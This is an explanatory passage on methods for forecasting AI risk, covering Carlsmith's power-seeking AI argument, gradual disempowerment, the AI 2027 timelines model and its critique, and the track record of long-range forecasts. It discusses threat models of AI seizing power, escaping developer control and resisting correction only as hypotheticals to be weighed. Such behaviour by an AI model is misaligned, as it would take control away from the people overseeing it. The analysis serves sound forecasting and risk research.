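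Soares objects that one could just as well split survival into steps and multiply their probabilities. If humanity needs twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, its chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith answers that people might survive even if not all three conditions are met. This is a good reply, because a step belongs in the product only if the outcome requires it, whether the argument is for catastrophe or for survival.

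The number of steps changed Soares's answer by 8 percentage points, but he and Carlsmith differ by more than 60. Most of that gap comes from their different views about AI and society. On premise 5, for example, Soares expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he expected them to keep allowing dangerous virus research after Covid-19. Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that kills 50 million people before someone stops it, and thinks countries would respond with research bans and even threats to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares concedes that such a disaster might change policy, but he thinks an AI that could kill that many people could probably kill everyone.

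### Other routes to the same outcome

A chain of premises gives the probability of reaching an outcome by one route. If there are other routes, the outcome is more likely than the chain suggests. In symbols, if A is the first route,

P(outcome) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(outcome given not A).

If A has a probability of 5 per cent, and other routes lead to the same outcome in 4 per cent of the futures without A, the outcome's total probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.8 per cent.

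Carlsmith acknowledges that his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. A commenter on the *Draft report* pointed out that 5 per cent amounts to 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Restating an estimate this way helps the author look for missing routes to disaster, because they have to ask whether everything else is safe.

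Authors can also overdo the search for routes to an outcome. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a total of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, though no single figure looks alarming. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this problem, the reverse of the one Yudkowsky complained about. Small overestimates add up across a long list, and if the routes share causes, treating them as independent makes the total too high. An author who lists ten routes should therefore ask how many would remain if, say, AI progress stopped for twenty years.

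### "Gradual Disempowerment"

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking AI because he finds other routes to existential catastrophe harder to imagine. He asks why people would fail to notice and correct a harmful system in time if it didn't resist correction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues try to answer that question in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. They think these institutions' dependence on human work matters more than people's ability to vote, strike and choose what to buy. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, firms no longer have this reason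 to serve people. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

Oil states are a partial test of the claim about governments, since they too can raise money without much help from most of their citizens. Several are autocracies, which fits the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the claim may apply less to countries that already have strong institutions.

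The next premises concern competition. A company that insists on close human oversight is slower than one that lets AI decide, and eventually loses to it. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes them even easier to replace. Companies can spend the profits from replacing people on influencing laws and public opinion so that they can replace more. Losing influence over either the economy or the state therefore makes it harder for people to keep influence over the other.

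Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system planning to take control. In the milder version, people stay well off, perhaps living on investments or state payments, but make fewer and fewer important decisions. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this account pushes in the same direction. People interpret changes, organise and fight back, sometimes before the changes arrive. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise set off major social conflict before anyone builds it, and that AI development could then branch or reverse. Carlsmith's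 examples of nuclear power and cloning also suggest that societies can reject a useful technology.

Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people might fail to notice and stop the process because their means of resistance weaken together. Workers whom AI has replaced can't threaten to strike, and a government with AI tools for shaping opinion can make it harder for citizens to organise. This is a good reply about the later stages, but a strike can still work while firms need their workers. The conclusion depends on whether people react before they lose their leverage, and Jedlička gives good reasons to think some would.

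### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to change society gradually, but they find this reassuring. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while remaining under human control.

*AI as Normal Technology* starts its argument by distinguishing the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products through society. For example, researchers build a language model, and a company uses it in a code editor. Some people then use the editor to make simple apps, but organisations may take much longer to change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in models need not cause an equally sudden change in the economy.

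Narayanan and Kapoor's other main premise is that people have many ways to control AI besides giving it the right goals. They can audit it, restrict its access to other systems and keep humans in charge of important decisions. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. If change is slow and control is possible, governments can deal with most risks by strengthening society's defences, without drastic restrictions on who may have powerful AI.

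The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough to make AI safe. The disagreement about AI progress matters more than the one about how AI spreads, because a company that automates its own research, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, could lose control of its models even if most hospitals and law firms were slow to adopt AI.

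In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer a different critic by separating two of their arguments. Their view of jobs assumes slow adoption, while their view of misuse relies on resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They argue that trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands is fragile because it relies on a single barrier. Evidence that offices are adopting AI quickly would therefore weaken their forecast about jobs without refuting their case for resilience.

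But Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends on governments acting well, because they also say that governments that don't invest in resilience may have to take harsher and less effective measures later. And better defences against criminals who use AI wouldn't necessarily help a company control AI that was doing the company's research. To argue that the company could keep control, Narayanan and Kapoor still need their premises about control and the speed of progress.

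Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most clearly with Kulveit and colleagues about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to gain an advantage by removing human oversight, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless companies to lose money. Both could be right about different industries. An advertising agency might lose little by letting AI make nearly all its decisions, while an airline that did the same could go out of business after one crash. Gradual disempowerment requires oversight to be a commercial burden in most of the economy, and researchers could study whether it is, one industry at a time.

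### Testing an argument

To test whether an argument is valid, a reader grants all the premises and asks whether the conclusion follows. Carlsmith's argument passes, because each premise assumes the earlier ones and the last one states the conclusion. Other arguments fail as stated. For example, even if every office in the world adopts AI slowly, an AI company could still improve its own models quickly.

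The premises then need evidence, which is scarce for claims about 2070. One solution is to find related claims that researchers can test on AI systems as they appear. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces Carlsmith's premises with closely related claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

Carlsmith's first premise is easier to update, because other forecasters keep estimating when advanced AI will arrive. He cited a 2017 survey in which experts gave a median chance of more than 30 or more than 50 per cent, depending on the question's wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Prediction markets and models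 based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s. The survey question is also stricter than premise 1, since an APS system has to beat people at only some tasks.

These are only forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues warn that all the methods have serious limitations. Carlsmith also chose 65 per cent after seeing some early dates, such as the April 2021 median forecast on Metaculus of 2038 for the first AGI. Changing the wording of a survey question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, but adding fifteen years to 2047 gives 2062, still before his deadline. Raising premise 1 from 65 to about 90 per cent therefore seems reasonable.

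That change raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1 to 7.1 per cent. Even complete certainty about premise 1 would raise it only to 7.9 per cent, because most of his doubt lies in the later premises. Earlier dates may also affect those premises. Carlsmith was hopeful about premise 3 partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling AI systems' objectives. If a shorter wait raises the probability of that premise from 40 to 50 per cent, the total rises from 7.1 to 8.9 per cent.

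A checklist can help an author find the routes to an outcome, though no test can show that they have found them all. Convergence Analysis cites a checklist by Kilian and his co-authors, who divide AI risks into misuse, accidents, structural risks and risks from AI agents themselves. Carlsmith's premises mainly cover risks from AI agents, so the checklist would prompt him to consider a dictator who uses obedient AI to stay in power forever, as well as the structural changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would also include large cyberattacks and financial market crashes. Convergence Analysis notes that these could do enormous harm without directly threatening humanity's future, so an author shouldn't count them as separate routes to existential catastrophe, though they could make other routes more likely.

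## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Carlsmith could give each of his six premises a probability because each is a short claim. A detailed scenario contains dozens of claims. If it has ten important details, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With twenty such details, the chance is about 1 per cent. Removing details makes a scenario more probable but often less believable, because the details supply the causes and motives that readers look for.

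### How detail misleads forecasters

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known test of this in 1983. Their participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

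The geometric mean of the estimates, which suits answers that range over several powers of ten, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. Under the conjunction rule, both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the forecasters rated them more than three times as probable. They made the same mistake about oil, giving 0.22 per cent to a 30 per cent fall in American consumption and 0.36 per cent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

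Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely the two are together. A break in relations for no stated reason is hard to imagine but seems quite likely after an invasion, and this higher probability raises their estimate for the whole story.

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both descriptions, so none gave contradictory answers. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce the error, so the experiment doesn't measure how much detail inflates forecasts in general. *Burdensome Details* suggests that the forecasters should have noticed the word "and" and cut their estimate at least fourfold. Looking for the word is good advice, but the right reduction depends on the detail. If an invasion were the only likely cause of a break in relations, mentioning it would hardly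 lower the probability, while naming the week of the invasion might lower it fiftyfold.

People make this mistake much less often when the question is asked differently. In another experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. About 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 31 per cent made the mistake. The share fell to 11 per cent when they made this extra estimate and also answered in numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages.

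Someone reviewing a scenario can use both changes. She could imagine 1,000 futures and write down how many include a Soviet invasion of Poland, how many of those also include a breakdown in relations, and how many include a breakdown without an invasion. The study didn't test this on questions as unfamiliar as the future of AI, but the exercise takes a few minutes and makes the error easy to see.

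### Branches that add up to more than one

Scenario planners hope that imagining several futures will correct overconfidence in one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years, tested whether it does and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes usually forecast better.

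One of Tetlock's exercises asked whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was considering leaving. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. The experts then judged more specific futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

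In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, LeCompte reports that the total probability people assigned grew as the scenarios became more detailed. Specialists inflated their estimates more than people from other fields did, and both groups inflated them more for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. Most scenarios about advanced AI describe drastic change in detail, and specialists write and review them.

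Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent doesn't correct the overestimate. Suppose an expert gives a country a 20 per cent chance of breaking up. She then imagines five ways it could happen, and each seems 15 per cent likely. She still thinks the country has an 80 per cent chance of holding together, so her total is 155 per cent. If she divides each probability by 1.55, her estimates become 52 per cent for holding together and 48 per cent for breaking up. Her estimate of a break-up has more than doubled, although she has learned nothing new.

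Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. Collins reports that after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, they didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Econlib (2006) adds that Tetlock's exercises, which also covered Japan's economy, led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

A total above 1 proves that some of the probabilities are wrong, but not which ones. Someone who had never thought about how a country could break up might be right to raise their estimate after imagining it. Tetlock's evidence on accuracy comes from very few topics, and Canada did not break up. If he had asked about a country that later did, the same exercise might have improved the forecasts.

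A safer procedure is to divide probabilities from the top down. The expert keeps her 20 per cent for a break-up and shares it among the five routes. If one of the routes is new to her, she can raise the 20 per cent, but she has to lower the other 80 per cent by the same amount. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament trained forecasters to imagine more futures without letting the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1.

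### The dispute over probabilities

Most scenario planners have avoided the problem by giving no probabilities. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the habit to Kahn and to Wack's team at Shell. One of Wack's associates remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking", along with modelling and mechanical extrapolation. General Electric, the other early corporate user of scenarios, did attach rough probabilities to four futures for the American consumer market. But Ian Wilson, who led that work, stopped doing this after he moved to the consultancy SRI International and began working closely with the Shell planners.

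Scenario planners in the Shell tradition give several reasons for not attaching probabilities to scenarios. Managers who see that one scenario has a 60 per cent chance will plan for it and neglect the others, although an unlikely scenario may be the most dangerous. Numbers also look more precise than the judgements behind them. Finally, teams rarely agree on how probable a scenario is, even though they can usually agree that it is plausible.

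Another objection is that probabilities must cover a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can write such a list for a long horizon. The Government Office for Science gave a similar reason for leaving probabilities out of its AI scenarios. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, also points to the drawbacks of basing probabilities about the future on past frequencies. This objection is especially strong for AGI because there are no past cases to count.

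Millett, who spent most of his career at the research organisation Battelle, supports attaching probabilities and draws on more than 100 scenario projects. In his experience, executives never treat all scenarios equally. They prefer the ones that fit their company's culture or their own hopes, and probabilities force them to consider likely scenarios they dislike. Planners also have to explain the probabilities they choose. If one gives a scenario 10 per cent and another gives it 50, their colleagues will ask why, and the answer may reveal an assumption hidden in the story.

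Probabilities can also change in an orderly way as news arrives. Suppose planners give a scenario of rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and then something happens that is twice as likely in that scenario as in the others. By Bayes' rule, its probability becomes

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.33,

or 33 per cent. Planners who only ever called the scenario plausible have no way to record the change, because it was plausible before and still is.

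Battelle used probabilities to build its scenarios as well as to rank them. Its analysts chose up to 24 factors, listed two to four possible states for each and gave every state an initial probability. They then judged how the states affected one another, as in the cross-impact tables described earlier. A computer program moved each probability towards 1 or 0, counted how often each combination of states occurred and reported the counts as probabilities. Any mistake in the experts' judgements also affects these probabilities.

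The energy researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith argued more generally in 2008 that a detailed storyline makes it harder for people to think of other ways to reach the same outcome, so a few vivid storylines without probabilities leave their users overconfident. If scenario writers don't say how likely a future is, users will decide for themselves, with less knowledge and probably without noticing. For example, an official who builds a sea wall high enough for one emissions scenario but not for another has made a judgement about how likely those scenarios are.

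The distant future is hard to predict even when scenarios have probabilities attached. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, observes that emissions become more uncertain further into the future because politics, technology and its costs can all change. High and low projections soon diverge so much that they are of little use. Morgan has suggested making energy models simpler as they reach further ahead, so that they become less detailed as confidence in them falls. This would suit AI scenarios too, though most become more elaborate as they approach their most speculative events.

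The case for probabilities seems stronger overall, if authors attach them to the right things. Treating all scenarios as equally likely, as the Shell planners advise, also assigns probabilities, and with even less basis than an expert's guess. Disagreement within a team is a reason to publish the range of its estimates. An incomplete list of scenarios can include "something else", although nobody will know exactly what probability to give it.

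A much harder objection to answer is that nobody can say what would count as a whole scenario, such as Open Frontier, coming true. A single event can be defined clearly, such as a freely downloadable model matching the best commercial one on a named test in 2029. An author can therefore give probabilities for a scenario's main events, and for broad outcomes such as a loss of human control, without giving one for the whole story.

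Possibility theory gives each scenario a degree of possibility instead of a probability. The degrees run from 0 to 1, at least one scenario must have a degree of 1, and the degree for "A or B" is the larger of the two degrees instead of their sum. Someone who adds a sixth scenario to a set of five therefore doesn't have to lower the others. However, the degrees can't be used to weigh costs. If a precaution costs £1 billion and would save £20 billion in one scenario, it pays on average when that scenario has a probability above 5 per cent. A finance ministry can't work out from a degree of possibility of 0.6 whether the probability is that high.

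Millett answers yes to the question in his title, provided that there is enough time and money and that the organisation's managers are comfortable with numbers. These conditions are sensible for a consultant, but it matters more to a reader whether the events are defined clearly enough to have probabilities.

### The model behind "AI 2027"

An author can tell one story and use a separate quantitative model to estimate how likely its main events are and when they might happen. *AI 2027* does this for the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do a human coder's job at an AI company much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the model's main forecasters.

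The simpler of its two methods uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model uses a reliability of 80 per cent. It starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes, and its central estimate is that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would need a horizon of 10 years.

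The forecasters gave about 40 per cent of their probability to a version in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40 per cent to one in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If T is the time for the first doubling, n doublings take nT in the steady version. In the accelerating one they take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

The table applies these formulas to the central estimates, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

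| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The model then adds some months for the coder to become cheap, and shortens the total because better AI should speed up AI research along the way. Finally, it runs many simulations with different inputs, such as a first doubling that takes from 2.5 to 9 months. This produces a range of dates with probabilities, which a story can't provide.

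A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model in June 2025, after reading its code. He mainly criticised the accelerating curve. In the formula above, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time can never exceed T / 0.1, or 45 months. At 45 months the horizon becomes infinite, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

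Titotal argues that nothing in the data favours this curve, though he accepts that a curve can break down eventually and still be a fair approximation for a few years. He found that two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, closely fitted METR's 11 data points, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The original model also treated the 10 per cent reduction as certain, though it is one of the inputs that most affect the result.

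Lifland and Jurkovic expected acceleration because, they argued, people need many new skills to go from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, but few to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. Titotal doubts that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither side had measurements that could settle the question, but the table shows that the answer could change Lifland's date by three years.

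Titotal also ran the model's formula for research speed-ups backwards in time. The formula implied that AI progress at the start of the forecast was already 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the help AI gave researchers was between 3 and 30 per cent. Checking a model against the recent past takes little effort, and the model's authors should have done it before publication.

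The forecasters preferred their other method, *benchmarks and gaps*. It estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and then adds time for each remaining gap between that and a superhuman coder. The write-up included a curve fitted to past scores, but Titotal found that the simulation didn't use it and started instead from dates the forecasters had chosen.

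Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared and accepted some of its points. He withdrew one of the arguments for acceleration and agreed that a widely shared graph of the accelerating trend did not represent the model. He replied that the fitted curve had informed the dates the forecasters chose, and a version of the model from the same month allowed for uncertainty about the 10 per cent. He still disagreed with titotal about method.

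The critique shows that the data supported a date around 2027 much less than the graphs suggested. It does not show that a superhuman coder will come later, and titotal didn't offer a date of his own. The episode also shows an advantage of models over stories. Anyone who disagreed with the 10 per cent could replace it and see how the forecast changed, whereas a reader who finds a chapter of a story implausible has to rewrite everything that follows.

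### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* is named after the year that Kokotajlo considered the most likely single year, although neither he nor his coauthors thought it was the median date. An invented distribution for the arrival of some technology shows that these claims are consistent.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–35 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
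| Probability | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 17% | 20% |
| Running total | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 63% | 80% | 100% |

The most likely year, or *mode*, is 2027. The *median*, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50 per cent, is 2029. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because a project can finish only slightly early but decades late.

An author with these beliefs could reasonably set a story in 2027, because it is the most likely single year, but would also think there was a 70 per cent chance that the technology would arrive later or not at all. Readers tend to take a year in a title as a central estimate, so the median should appear next to it. They should also know how sensitive each figure is. In the Reddit user's experiment, an absurd starting point barely changed the most likely date but moved the median to 2035.

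In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a larger one, the AI Futures Model. It still uses the trend in time horizons, but also represents how people, AI and the computing power for experiments combine to produce research. In the model, AI first automates coding, then learns to judge which experiments are worth running, and finally improves itself to superintelligence. The model therefore forecasts both when advanced AI arrives and how fast the takeoff is in a single calculation.

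The new model's date for the full automation of coding was some years later than the old one's, largely because it included a smaller AI speed-up of research before that point. The group moved its dates earlier again in the spring of 2026. People who respond to evidence should be expected to revise their forecasts, but these revisions are large compared with the few months that separate the main events of *AI 2027*. Titotal's complaint about the curve still applies, because one of the new model's main inputs is how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon gets, which is the same kind of assumption as the old 10 per cent. The new model also has more inputs that nobody can measure well, such as how good an AI's judgement about experiments is, and each needs its own justification.

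### Conditional forecasts

Scenario authors can add probabilities to a story without modelling everything. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a proposal by Tetlock and the researcher Peter Scoblic to have forecasters answer questions drawn from scenarios. The planners pick early events, or signposts, that would suggest the world was moving towards one scenario rather than another. For the British "Transformation Economy", one signpost might be that call centres employ a quarter fewer people in 2028 than in 2026. Forecasters then give each signpost a probability, and within a few years it will be clear whether it happened.

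*Integrated strategic forecasting* presents a similar method from RAND and Metaculus. It points out that scenario planning can't show policymakers which futures are more likely, while crowds of forecasters can estimate likelihoods only for very narrow questions. It is hard to find narrow questions whose answers would help with the broad one. Forecasters could spend months predicting the next model's test scores without learning much about whether people will keep control of AI.

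The Forecasting Research Institute developed *conditional trees* to attach probabilities to scenarios. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change their view of a distant outcome. The expert estimates the probability of that event, and the probability of the outcome both if the event happens and if it doesn't. These two cases become branches of the tree, and the interviewer can ask what the expert would look for next on each one.

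The Brier score gives a simple way to calculate how informative a question is. Let c be the probability that the event happens, a the probability of the distant outcome if it does, and b the probability of the outcome if it doesn't. Today's forecast should then be

p = c·a + (1 − c)·b.

A forecaster who never learns the answer expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) on the distant question. Learning the answer improves the expected score by

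c(1 − c)(a − b)².

Dividing this by p(1 − p) gives the share of the uncertainty that answering the question is expected to remove. The next table uses invented figures for someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes its developer's control and does $1 billion of damage | 20% | 30% | 5% | 11% |
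| An AI seizes power in a small country | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 3% |
| A new AI wins a mathematics contest | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.1% |

A good question has an uncertain answer that would make a large difference to the forecast. A coup by an AI would change the forecast most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it will probably teach the forecaster very little. The contest could go either way, but its result would hardly change the forecast. A scenario author can use the same test to find the events in a story that deserve the most attention.

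In 2024, the institute reported a trial in which it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their views on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average question due to be settled by 2030 was nine times as informative as comparison questions taken from among the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

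That is a large difference, but it comes from eight people's opinions about how their opinions would change, and it doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. Researchers can check only the forecast for the scenario that happens. If the AI never escapes, nobody will find out whether 30 per cent was a good estimate for a world in which it did.

A conditional forecast can also mislead anyone who uses it to choose a policy. Forecasters might reasonably give catastrophe a higher probability if governments pass strict AI laws than if they don't, because governments are more likely to pass such laws after a frightening accident. The laws could still reduce the danger. A minister needs to know instead what would happen if the government passed the laws in the present circumstances.

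People may also fail to follow their own conditional forecasts. Collins reports that when events surprised Tetlock's experts, the foxes changed their views by about 59 per cent of the amount Bayes' rule required, and the hedgehogs by only 19 per cent. If an AI did escape and cause $1 billion of damage, a forecaster who had promised to move from 10 to 30 per cent might stop at 22 or 14 per cent. If the promise was in writing, other people could at least ask why the forecaster hadn't kept it.

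## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but several researchers have checked forecasts that people made in the 1960s and 1970s about the year 2000. They typically find that between a third and a half came true. The figure depends so much on who chooses and judges the forecasts that one futurist has scored both 86 and 7 per cent.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

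In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century, 33 years away. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry mark each forecast on a five-point scale, from a truly remarkable prediction to "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark fell in the top two grades.

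*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their highest marks to the forecasts of lasers, cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave their lowest marks to those of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives.

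In computing and communications, about 80 per cent of the forecasts were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to a sustained trend in computing, where falling costs let more people experiment and their work pushed costs down further. The economist John Kay points out that someone who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicine forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated change only in electronics. Kahn and Wiener may therefore have done well in computing because they expected rapid progress everywhere and computing happened to progress rapidly, rather than because they understood it especially well.

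Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for Open Philanthropy, considered whether they meant something weaker. But they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. That is a range of 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have thought each innovation on the main list was more than 83 per cent likely. Someone who gave all 100 innovations a 90 per cent chance, and saw 45 of them happen, would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 per cent.

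In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, draws a milder lesson. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but separates that from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. The distinction is fair, though a planner who had trusted Kahn and Wiener's stated confidence would have prepared for twice as many innovations as arrived.

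It is also hard to say whether 45 per cent is a good result. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were, so there is nothing to compare it with.

### Comparing methods and horizons

Mullins (2018) used a much larger and more varied sample in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Her team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts were all made for at least ten years ahead, and covered population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment as well as technology. Researchers could check 435 of them, usually against at least two sources, and a senior analyst reviewed each verdict.

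A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the predicted time. For example, a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 35 per cent of the forecasts succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating measured trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
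| Judging trends without figures | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 1 |

Trends, models and scenarios clearly beat an uninformed guess, which Mullins estimates would succeed 21 per cent of the time. That guess is easy to beat because it comes from picking a year at random, and anyone who knew which way the world's population was heading could have done better. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but she tested only whether each method did significantly worse, and treated any that did not as better. The experts passed this test with a success rate below 21 per cent because the sample was too small to prove that they were worse.

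The ranking of methods is also less informative than it looks. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one RAND study of 1964, and all the unquantified trend judgements came from one NASA report, so the table partly compares RAND with NASA. The methods were also used on different subjects. Economic forecasts did worst, at 18 per cent, and more than half of them came from scenarios and gaming. Economic forecasts based on trends might have done just as badly.

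Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34 per cent of the time, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36 per cent of the time. The permitted error grew with the horizon, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine years for a 30-year forecast, and the sample contained no short forecasts. The similar success rates therefore don't show that distance has no effect on accuracy. In an earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), the same team compared short and long horizons and found that long forecasts were less accurate. They tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only its method and horizon had a significant effect on accuracy.

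Mullins also finds that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but she could calculate this only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. A forecast of a Moon colony by 1990, for example, was at least 28 years too early when she wrote, but it is left out of her calculation because no colony had been built. Forecasts were therefore probably more optimistic about timing than her figures suggest.

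### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they aren't forecasting specialists and weren't selected for their past successes. He commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and excluded their stories. It hired contractors to score the hundreds of predictions it found. The table covers those with a horizon of 30 years or more.

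| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring the ambiguous and near misses | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were much easier, such as that there would be no time travel. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty. Of the difficult predictions, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17.

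*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb's own account, describes the novelists' predictions as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky goes further, arguing that if novelists could do this well with hardly any effort, people should take today's much more careful forecasts of advanced AI seriously.

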